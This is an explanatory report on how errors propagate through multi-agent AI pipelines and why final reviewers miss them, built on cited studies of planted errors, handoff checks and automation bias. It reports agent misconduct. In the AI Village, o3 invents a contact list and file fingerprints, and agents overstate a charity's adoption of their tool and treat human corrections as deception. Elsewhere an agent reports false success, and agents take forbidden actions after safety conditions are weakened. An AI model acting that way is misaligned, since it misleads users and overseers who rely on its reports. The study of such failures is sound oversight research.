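# Unreviewed intermediate outputs in multi-agent AI pipelines and the attribution of failures

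## What are intermediate outputs, and what does a final review check?

In a multi-agent pipeline, several AI agents each do one step of a task and pass the result on. One agent might pull figures from a company's accounts, another might calculate trends from those figures, and a third might write them up. The person who asked for the report usually receives only the write-up. Everything the earlier agents produced is an intermediate output, which a later step uses but the recipient may never see.

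Later agents build on intermediate outputs, including any mistakes in them. By the time a person reads the finished report, other agents may have reworded a mistake, used it in calculations and explained it. If the reader misses it and someone finds it later, the organisation that ran the pipeline also has to work out whether an agent did its step badly, somebody skipped a check, or no rule required one.

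### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

People use the word "agent" loosely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves it for a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through software tools such as a web search or a file editor, observes the result, and repeats. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent under this definition. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, similarly distinguishes agents, which direct their own process, from workflows, where ordinary code fixes the path in advance. Real pipelines often mix the two, with code fixing the order of the steps and a model carrying out each one with more or less freedom. The distinction matters little for how errors spread, because a wrong number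 does the same damage whether a looping agent or a single model call produced it.

In the simplest pipeline, agents run in a fixed order and each works from what the previous one produced. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, gives the example of a law firm that drafts contracts with four agents. The first picks a template, the second adapts its clauses to the negotiated terms, the third compares the draft with the regulations, and the fourth assesses the risks. Microsoft advises against this design when early stages might produce poor work and later stages can't reasonably be kept from using it. This advice is sound but hard to apply, because language models make occasional mistakes at every stage.

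A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Some developers use the term more narrowly, as in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, where a handoff happens only when control of a conversation moves to a specialist agent. If a manager agent instead calls the specialist and uses its answer to write the reply, OpenAI describes the specialist as a tool. The wider meaning is more useful for tracing errors, because a manager agent can copy a wrong summary into its reply without giving up control of the conversation.

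It is unclear how common long pipelines are. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, call them the dominant architecture for complex, high-stakes AI tasks, but give no usage figures. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. The exceptions included coding products that delegate sub-tasks to worker agents, and customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist. These routing systems typically pass on the whole original query, which makes misunderstanding unlikely.

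### What agents pass to one another

Extracted figures are the most obvious kind of intermediate output. Others include code patches that another agent goes on to test or build on, and plans. Engineers at Anthropic describe a setup in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks and a coding agent then worked through the list. If such a list leaves out a feature, the coding agent can finish every item and still deliver the wrong program.

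Summaries can go wrong less visibly by keeping a fact but losing its consequence. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent notices that nobody has given the security approval needed to share a document. The note to the next agent mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

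Intermediate outputs also include status records, which are logs, checklists and files that show what work exists or is finished. Agents may take a record's existence as evidence for its contents. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of the list. Every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the contacts while humans repeatedly told them there were none.

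The final deliverable is the product that goes to the person or system that asked for the work. Whether a document counts as one depends on who uses it next. A market summary is a final deliverable if a manager reads it, but an intermediate output if another agent turns it into a sales forecast.

### An invented example

The company, people and figures in this example are fictional, though the pattern follows an illustration by Singh and Pawar about Boeing's costs.

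A manager at an investment firm asks for a short report on a company's costs. A research agent reads the company's annual accounts and reports costs of $71 million, but the figure in the accounts is $63 million. An analyst agent compares the $71 million with the previous year's costs, correctly given as $66 million, and finds a rise of 7.6% (5 divided by 66). With the right figure, it would have found a fall of 4.5% (3 divided by 66). A writing agent then attributes the supposed rise to higher supplier prices. The manager reads the report and approves it without seeing the accounts.

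Only the research agent introduced a wrong number, but the final report also contains a wrong percentage, a trend in the wrong direction, and an explanation for something that did not happen.

### Where a check can stand

This pipeline has four points where someone could add a check. The errors a check can catch depend largely on what the checker can see at that point.

The earliest place to check an output is inside the agent's own step. Anthropic advises that agents get "ground truth" from their surroundings as they work, for example by running the code they have just written. Similarly, the research agent could go back to the accounts and compare its figure with the table. No other step in the example is as close to the source. But an agent that misread a table once may misread it the same way again. Microsoft describes a partial remedy, the maker-checker loop, in which a second agent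 criticises the first agent's draft and returns it for changes. A second agent built on the same model may still miss the same errors.

A boundary check examines one agent's output before the next agent uses it. The check can be a few lines of code, as in Anthropic's example of testing that an outline meets certain criteria before a model writes the document from it. A person can also do the checking. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, has a setting that sends an agent's output to a human, who either approves it or returns it with comments. A developer can turn this on for a single agent in a chain. In the example, a checker between the research agent and the analyst agent would receive the $71 million as a bare number, before the analyst agent had used it.

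Boundary checks are easier to automate when agents pass each other fixed fields instead of free text. For example, an insurance agent can hand over a claim number, an incident date and an amount, and software can confirm that nothing is missing. Reid and colleagues rate this among the most valuable technical measures. But a complete form can contain a wrong entry. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for rule-based checks between agents, distinguishes a well-formed message from one that also obeys the relevant rules, such as those on prices or payouts. A check that the "costs" field contains a number would pass both 71 and 63, and the checker would need the accounts to tell which is correct.

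Developers can also place a check just before an action that is hard to undo. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes approvals that pause a run before an agent cancels an order, edits something or runs a command. The approver sees the proposed action, but sees the reasoning and data behind it only if the developers chose to display them. The cost report would not trigger such an approval because writing a paragraph changes nothing outside the pipeline, but selling the company's shares based on that paragraph might.

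Finally, an end check covers only the final deliverable. The manager in the example makes this kind of check, and some automatic checks are also limited in this way by design. In OpenAI's toolkit, tests on incoming material run only for the first agent in a chain, and tests on outgoing material run only for the agent that produces the final output. If a developer attached either kind to the analyst agent, in the middle of the chain, it would not run. OpenAI warns about this and suggests putting checks beside the individual tools that agents use.

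A good final result does not show that the earlier steps were sound. Sun and colleagues gave 64 handoff notes to agents that had to choose an action. Nearly all the notes had weakened or lost a safety condition that an earlier agent had correctly identified. The agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs, but in only 1.6% when the researchers added an instruction to check authorisation first. Even with that instruction, 95.3% of the notes still failed to present the condition as binding. An observer who looked only at the final actions would have seen almost nothing wrong, and another agent could later pick up the same notes without the extra instruction.

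### Completeness, consistency and correctness

When a manager approves a report, it is often unclear what the approval covers. The manager may have judged whether the report is complete, consistent with itself, or correct, meaning that it agrees with its sources, and each of these judgements requires different evidence.

To judge completeness, the reviewer needs to compare the report with the original request. A pipeline may not include this comparison. Reid and colleagues describe a "task verification gap", where each agent's work is checked but no agent compares the whole with what the user wanted. The reviewer can judge consistency from the report alone, by checking that the totals add up and that the text matches the tables. Judging correctness requires the sources.

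The cost report does well on completeness and consistency. It answers the manager's question, $71 million is 7.6% more than $66 million, and higher supplier prices would explain a rise. The analyst agent's accurate arithmetic helps hide the error, since a mistake there might have made the manager suspicious. Only a comparison with the accounts would show that the report is wrong.

An experiment by Singh and Pawar shows how far consistency and correctness can come apart. Their pipeline had a research agent, an analyst agent, a writing agent and a reviewing agent, and the reviewing agent checked internal consistency without access to any source documents. The researchers planted 346 false numbers in the research agent's output, across 140 questions about company filings. They then compared an end check with boundary checks after every agent's step, using the same automatic number-matching tool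 in both cases. (They also measured what share of the planted errors survived, which is a separate question from how good the reports looked.)

With boundary checks, 68.6% of the reports were free of planted errors, compared with 20.0% with the end check. However, an evaluator gave the reports with boundary checks a lower average quality score, 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The evaluator scored internal consistency and did not have the correct figures, so its scores could not reflect the improvement in accuracy.

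The lower score had some basis, though. In about a third of the cases where a boundary check caught a false number, a later agent omitted the number instead of correcting it. The reports became more correct but, in places, less complete. A single "quality" score or a single signature from a manager doesn't show that trade-off. Singh and Pawar worked with financial figures, which can be checked against one right answer. Consistency and correctness are harder to distinguish in a legal argument or a market forecast.

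A claim can also be correct in this sense and still be false. If the company had misprinted its own accounts, a reviewer who carefully compared the claim with them would pass the misprint. Some claims have no source to compare with. The writing agent's remark about supplier prices did not come from the accounts or the other agents, so a reviewer checking for correctness should ask where it came from, even if the figures around it are right.

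### Three possible diagnoses

Suppose that somebody at the investment firm later notices the $63 million. The firm will want to know what failed, and there are three broad diagnoses:

- Execution failure: an agent or reviewer did its assigned work badly, given its inputs and instructions.
- Missing review: somebody skipped or bypassed a check that the firm had required or planned, or the reviewer did not have the evidence that the check needed.
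- Absent policy: no rule said that anyone had to check the output, or who should do it, or what they should check it against.

The example does not show which of these applies. The research agent reported a wrong number, which looks like an execution failure, but it may have received a garbled scan of the accounts or instructions that did not say which of two cost lines to use. The analyst agent calculated correctly from what it received. The writing agent made up a reason for the rise. It did its work badly if its instructions limited it to facts from the other agents, but it did as instructed if it was told to suggest likely causes.

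It is just as unclear whether the manager was at fault. If the firm's procedure required comparing the report with the accounts, then approving it without doing so was a missing review. If the firm had only ever asked managers to read reports for clarity, the manager did the job as the firm defined it, and the fault lies in the absent policy. To choose between these readings, an investigator would need records that the example does not include, such as the instructions to each agent, the document that the research agent opened, and any written review policy. More than one diagnosis may also be correct. For example, the research agent could have misread a clear document at a firm that had no rule about checking the agent's figures.

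## How does an early error reach the finished work?

People often estimate the reliability of a long pipeline by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%.

This calculation is useful as a warning, but it doesn't forecast errors well because it assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that later steps never correct earlier errors, and both assumptions are usually false.

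Errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others and agents built on the same model share weaknesses. Suppose 5% of a firm's source documents are scans that no agent can read, and the rest are easy. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and 95% of ten-step runs succeed, because the failures all fall in the same few runs. Fewer runs would succeed if errors were independent. Dependence can also lower the success rate, since an agent that receives a bad input may succeed much less often than its usual 95%. But a later agent may notice and correct a wrong figure, or leave it out.

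Multiplying the success rates of individual subtasks is only a rough guide to how often whole jobs succeed, as results from a simulated company show. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 11 agents had separate roles in six departments and could access only their own department's systems. Some jobs were chains of subtasks. In the operational chains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the subtasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 69%. Multiplication would put Claude Sonnet 4.6 well behind on whole jobs, but both models completed 50% of them. The scoring partly explains this. Once a subtask failed, the researchers counted every later one as failed too, so a model that failed early in the chain lost more subtasks than one that failed at the end.

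Adding agents seems to reduce accuracy. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents that looked up answers themselves with set-ups in which one agent could pass the work to another. Across 32 combinations of model and question set, the set-up that allowed delegation was less accurate in 22 and more accurate in 7. These totals don't show what went wrong at the handoffs.

### How a mistake changes form

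In the fictional cost report, a research agent reads $63 million in a company's accounts as $71 million. The mistake is easy to find at this point, because anyone with the accounts can check that number against a single line.

The analyst agent then treats the $71 million as correct. In many pipelines, it has little means of checking the figure. Singh and Pawar built their pipeline so that each agent received only the previous agent's text, without the source documents or any indication of where a figure came from or how certain it was. They consider this typical of pipelines built with popular toolkits.

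Next, the analyst agent uses the figure to calculate a rise of 7.6%. This percentage isn't in the accounts, so a checker can't look it up. The checker has to work out which two figures it came from, find both in the accounts and redo the division.

The writing agent then turns the calculation into prose. A sentence such as "higher supplier prices pushed up costs" contains no number. If the writing agent also leaves out the $71 million, the final report may contain no figure that a checker could compare with the accounts, even though its main conclusion is still wrong.

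Doubts tend to disappear as work moves through a pipeline. In the AI Village experiment, agents regularly condense their own records to save space. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this process keeps a note that an issue "has been resolved" but drops the uncertainty behind it. In one case, the agents offered a benefits-checking tool to the charity Heifer International and received a polite rejection. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

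Agents can also store a mistake where others will find it. Yu and colleagues saw agents search for an existing incident record with the wrong identifier, fail to find it, and create a new one. This left the database with an incorrect record that looked like any other.

Missing information affects later steps in much the same way as false information. In the simulated company, the agent that maintained help articles had the worst results of the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it started a job than when it came late in the chain. Earlier agents had often failed to send it the text of the article it was supposed to publish, and an agent without that text can fail even if it does its own step competently.

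The choice of model affects how often safety conditions weaken in handoff notes. Sun and colleagues ran the same 216 test cases with each of six model configurations. Conditions lost their binding force in 16% of cases with one version of Qwen3.5 and in 70% with one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Following 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar also measured how much harder it becomes to detect errors as they move through their four-agent pipeline for answering questions about company filings. In this experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

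Immediately after the research agent finished its step, a program changed two or three numbers per question. It raised or lowered amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other agents then ran as normal.

The researchers checked the output of every stage in two ways. The larger model GPT-4o acted as a judge, looking for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures. A simple program compared the numbers in the output with the correct figures to find mismatches. The table gives the share of the 346 planted errors that each method detected.

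| Output examined | AI judge | Number-matching program | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst agent | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writing agent | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewing agent (final report) | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest fall comes at the first handoff, where the analyst agent turns extracted figures into calculations. The reviewing agent's step makes little difference because that agent mostly edits. In the second column, the program missed 8% of the errors at the start and a third by the end, even though it had the right answers throughout.

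In the final report, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both instruments. This figure may include many errors that were no longer there, because a false number counts as a miss even if an agent has dropped it from the report. In a separate run of the pipeline with another model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers were still present at the end. Singh and Pawar describe the 23.7% as errors that survived undetected, which probably overstates the problem.

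The paper also states that every error was detectable at the first stage, but its own figure is 97.7%. The data support the weaker claim that at least one instrument caught every error at some stage.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are better judges. The best model Singh and Pawar tried, a version of Qwen3.5, caught 87.0% of the errors in the research agent's output. They did not run it on the later stages, so any claim about how quickly its advantage would shrink is a projection.

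### Which errors spread and which get repaired

Some kinds of error spread much further than others. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one error near the start of a chain of calculations and counted how many later stages it corrupted. They ran the test 750 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using chains of three to seven stages.

False material in the agent's context, conflicting results from different agents, and acting too early each corrupted every later stage, of which there was one in the shortest chain and five in the longest. An ambiguous instruction corrupted fewer later stages, averaging 0.7 in the shortest chain and 3.7 in the longest, because the agent sometimes guessed the intended operation correctly. A failing software tool corrupted none, because the agent noticed the failure and did the sum by hand.

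The spread of the error is not very surprising, because each stage used the number from the stage before, and a wrong number would produce more wrong numbers unless somebody fixed it. The test also used a single agent working through the stages, with prompts that imitated the failures of a team. It does show when the agent made repairs. A broken tool is easy to notice because it causes an obvious failure, while a wrong number looks just like a right one.

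Retrying did not help with the three worst kinds of error, because the faulty material was still there on the second attempt. The pattern also held, though less clearly, when the researchers presented the same arithmetic as a loan application passing through four roles. In that version, the agent recovered from tool failures in 70% of runs, down from 100%.

A follow-up test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to explaining why errors persist. They told the agent it could correct anything suspicious and gave it a trustworthy copy of the earlier value. It recovered from 67% of the errors that had otherwise tended to spread. When they removed the copy but kept the permission, recovery fell to 8%. The test was small, with 24 matched pairs of runs, but the large difference suggests that the agent could fix the errors and mainly lacked something to compare them with.

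### Documents that pass through many edits

Agents also damage correct documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

The study used tasks that can be undone, because judging thousands of edits by hand would have been impractical. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original ledger. A program compares the two and gives a score, with 100% meaning that nothing of substance has changed. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the model saw the current files but could not go back to the original. An agent that receives a document from another agent often can't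 see the original either.

After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was half. The table compares the three best scores with each model's score after one round trip raised to the tenth power, which is the score expected if every round trip kept the same share of the content.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | Predicted by multiplication |
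|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

All three did better than the multiplication predicts, partly because the damage was uneven. Models got through many round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These large losses account for about 80% of all the damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. The average therefore includes both nearly intact documents and badly damaged ones.

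Weaker models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, which a reader might notice from the length, while the strongest models mostly left content in place but introduced errors into it.

Scores fell as documents got longer. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) and 60% on documents of about 10,000 tokens. Giving models basic tools for handling files and running code did not help, although Laban and colleagues note that their set-up was simple. Computer code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files almost perfectly.

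These scores are easy to overinterpret, because few people ask for 20 major reorganisations of the same file. Laban told IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". The scores also go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Newer models probably do better still, though by how much is unknown. The finding most likely to last is that a good score after one or two edits does little to predict the score after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but finished at 48% and 64% respectively.

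### The contact list that never existed

In a well-documented case of an error that arose naturally, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts that the agents in the AI Village wanted for an event they were planning. *Season 2 Recap*, by the experiment's organisers, AI Digest, helps to explain why the other agents took so long to stop searching for it.

According to AI Digest, o3 made things up more often than the other three agents, which tended to accept what they read and write it into their memories. The agents began each session by reading those memories, so a day later all four appeared to remember something that one of them had invented. The four matching memories came from a single source, which made them weaker evidence than they seemed.

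The agents then produced more material that seemed to support the list. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an AI-summarised timeline of the project, records that o3 reported digital fingerprints for missing files. A digital fingerprint is a string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, so a missing file can't have one. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but collected the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. Someone who didn't know this history might have mistaken the new list for the recovered original.

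Human corrections had little effect at first. The agents held a related false belief that sign-ups for the event had gone missing. An organiser told them that one agent had probably invented this and that all of them had then recorded it. Each such correction had to outweigh several stored records that contradicted it.

After four days the agents accepted that the list had never existed. The event went ahead and 23 people came. Someone who judged the project only by the event would not have seen the time lost on the list. These were models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be less credulous. Kozobarich also describes a Village incident in which agents spent a day searching for an imaginary document, then treated the humans' correction as an attempt to deceive them.

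### How often errors die out

Many early errors never reach the finished work. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, 92.2% of the planted numbers were present in the analyst agent's output, 65.9% in the writing agent's and 60.7% in the final report. That last figure is the survival rate, the share of early errors still present in the final deliverable. (Adding checks at each handoff reduced it to 16.2%.)

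Most of the decline came when the writing agent condensed the analysis into a few paragraphs. Some of the missing numbers were probably cut only to meet the word limit, and results based on them may have stayed in the text. For example, a writing agent can drop the $71 million but keep the 7.6% rise based on it, and a count of the remaining numbers would then wrongly treat the error as gone.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*. They had chains of two or three models write about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each model revising the previous one's text. In the main set of 500 runs, which had no planted errors, they split each answer into individual claims and followed these from one model to the next. The table shows what happened to these claims.

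| What the next model did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim's meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

The models corrected more errors than they left in place, and few claims got worse. In the three-model chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, because the models removed some true material along with the false.

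Some of the improvement in that comparison may come from switching to a model that scores better on this measure. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for the first position in the chain, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for the third, so it appears that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always finished. A separate test with the models in different orders suggests that revision still helped. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 or 0.34, which is better than the 0.42 it scored when it wrote first, but the gain is only a little over half as large.

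Later agents seem to repair errors when they have some independent access to the truth and pass them on when they don't, which would explain why errors faded in these chains but mostly survived in the financial pipeline. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, the models received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were covered in any large model's training data. A model trained on text about photosynthesis can correct a mistake about where it takes place without looking anything up. Models can't supply a particular company's costs in this way, and Singh and Pawar's later agents had no filings to consult. Chen and colleagues' test with the trustworthy value also supports this explanation.

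Whether an early error is caught depends partly on the field of work. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in software surface quickly because a program can test the code. In legal work, someone qualified has to assess the result, and in long-term planning there may be nothing to test a plan against, so early mistakes build up.

An error can also persist without causing harm. With GPT-5.4 mini, Sun and colleagues found that safety conditions were weakened in 23% of cases, but the next agent never took a forbidden action. With one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 65% and 58%, so a weakened condition usually led to a forbidden action. A pipeline that has avoided harm with one model could therefore become dangerous after a change of model, even if the handoff notes get no worse.

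### Planted errors and natural ones

Much of this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted. Because they know what is wrong, where the error entered and what the right value was, they can follow it through every stage and compare runs that differ in only one respect. To produce Singh and Pawar's table from natural errors, researchers would first have had to find all of them.

Planting errors can't show how often agents make mistakes on their own. A survival rate of 60.7% might be a serious problem or a negligible one, depending on whether the research agent gets one figure in ten wrong or one in ten thousand.

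Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, for two reasons. First, a planted number sits among unaltered figures, so it may clash with a nearby total. An agent that reads the wrong row of a table will probably take several figures from that row, and these will agree with one another. Second, natural errors may fall where models are weakest. If a confusing table layout misled the research agent, a checking agent built on the same model may misread it too, whereas a randomly altered number has no such connection to the checker's weaknesses.

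Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, which would be harder to notice but would often do less damage. Altering numbers also can't reproduce omissions, such as the missing article text in the simulated company.

Studies of natural errors have the opposite weakness. Yu and colleagues show that whole jobs fail far more often than single roles, but they had to read selected records to work out why. The AI Village is a single case, which people recorded partly because it was so strange. Jamshidi and colleagues came closest to measuring how natural errors travel, but they used textbook topics, where the models could draw on their own knowledge. To measure how often errors survive in its own pipeline, a firm would have to check a sample of intermediate outputs against their sources, then count how many of the errors it found also appear in the finished work.

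## Why do reviewers of the finished work miss such errors?

A reviewer of finished work may miss an error because they lack the evidence that would expose it, have the evidence but don't use it, or have too much to review. These causes need different remedies. In the cost report example, the manager could not have caught the wrong figure by reading more carefully, because the report did not include the accounts. If the accounts had been attached and the manager had never opened them, adding more documents would not have helped.

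### Reviewers who lack the evidence

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that was asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not contain enough information to say. One of the passages gave a price range per square foot, but the answer looks careful on its own. An AI judge that saw only the answer found no error in any of three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out the contradiction.

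A better judge did not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges with very different prices on claims already labeled as sound or faulty. The score averaged the share of faulty claims a judge flagged and the share of sound claims it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that they found with all of it. For the cost report, this might mean a single page of the accounts, though somebody would have to pick the right page.

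Revising work on the advice of an uninformed reviewer can also make it worse. In a test of following instructions, a system's answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After the system revised them using reports from a judge that could not see the instructions, they met 70%. When the researchers instead told the system to revise its answers without a report, they met 87%.

Missing evidence is a particular problem when several files agree with one another. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested AI models on 300 office and technical tasks using different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. In one task, an agent had to collect a résumé and a declaration from each of six people, then file the documents, fill in a register, and remind anyone who had not sent both.

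One person sent a résumé and a declaration, and later a revised résumé. The model GPT-5.6 Luna, running in a harness called Hermes, saved the revised résumé but left out the declaration, which was still valid. It recorded the declaration as missing and sent the person an unnecessary reminder. The archive, the register and the reminder were consistent with one another. The agent then checked the seven files it had downloaded and reported success.

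Someone who reviewed only these outputs would have no reason to doubt that the person had not sent a declaration. The original messages would show the mistake. The agent had seen a list of the attachments to those messages, but it checked only the files it had selected, not whether it had missed any relevant ones. In a different harness, the same model received the same list and completed the task correctly.

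Agents rarely recover from a faulty check of their own work. Yao and colleagues examined 5,600 runs and found 962 cases in which an agent's check overlooked a requirement or contradicted the visible evidence. The agent fully recovered in only 7 of them, compared with 655 of 729 cases in which it had used a tool wrongly. Recovery from faulty checks is rare partly because an agent that wrongly marks its task as finished is unlikely to continue. The runs used single agents, but the final check in a multi-agent pipeline can fail in the same way.

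### Reviewers who have the evidence but do not use it

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's completed work. They built Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the record of an agent's run into a diagram of its steps. Users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs.

The 20 participants, who all used AI agents at least weekly, reviewed completed jobs and judged whether the agent had succeeded. In all 46 sessions, they had an ordinary chat interface with the original prompt, a progress list and the final output. In half of the sessions, they also had the diagram.

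The researchers ran an agent on realistic jobs, chose recorded runs that had gone wrong, and replayed the same run to each participant who reviewed that job. In two jobs the prompt misstated what the user wanted, and in the other two the agent failed to follow the prompt. Using recorded failures avoids some of the artificiality of errors planted by hand. However, because every job contained an error, a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the study can't show whether the diagram also led people to reject good work.

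Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram and 15 of 23 with it. The benefit varied between jobs.

| Job | Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs | Agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news articles | Prompt swapped the destinations of two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Listing books | Prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
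| Adding customer reviews | Agent added old reviews as well as new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. For the book list, participants could see branches leading to two sheets when there should have been three. The diagram helped little with the CVs, because the agent had carried out the right steps but made a factual mistake within one of them. For the customer reviews, the diagram showed that the agent had read the existing reviews without using them to filter the new ones, but four of the six participants missed this.

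Wu and colleagues also recorded how participants checked the work. Some looked at several sources separately, while others compared them, for instance by checking the output against the prompt or by rerunning a step and comparing its result with the final output.

| How participants checked | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 | No sessions |
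| Final output only | 1 of 10 | No sessions |
| Diagram only | Not possible | 0 of 2 |
| Output and diagram, separately | Not possible | 4 of 8 |
| Comparison between sources | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Comparing sources looks much more effective than reading the output alone, but participants chose how to check, so these figures don't isolate the effect of comparison. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to notice errors, and people who already suspect a problem have more reason to compare. Still, people who compared sources did fairly well even without the diagram, so the diagram's extra information probably wasn't the only thing that mattered.

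The interviews suggest that participants often missed errors when looking at the output because they tended to check that the expected items were there, not that their contents were right. One participant who wrongly approved the CV screening had seen three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, one of them marked as a fit, and said "so I assumed it worked".

People can also miss an error and still feel sure of their judgement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect,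 and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. This is a problem for final review because agents tend to fix visible failures along the way, so the remaining errors are more likely to be silent.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a manager accepts a false cost figure. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

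A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how much wrong suggestions can reduce reviewers' accuracy. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

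These radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, so they did not lack evidence. However, the suggestions came from the researchers rather than a real AI system, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice. Reviewing a written report is also a different task, in which automation bias could be weaker or stronger.

The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A final reviewer has a similar reason not to reject a figure, since doing so may mean finding its source and redoing everything based on it.

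Checking less is sometimes reasonable, because checking everything wastes time when errors are rare and easy to fix. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low or when the system had repeatedly done well. But this habit can let a rare, serious error through, and a run of good reports is weak evidence that the next one doesn't rely on a misread table. Several participants didn't realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

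### Too much to review

Software developers have more experience than most people of reviewing agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly. The developers rarely watched agents work, and those who did mostly skimmed the log. The paper suggests this was because they usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. They discussed reviewing the result afterwards more than any other form of oversight.

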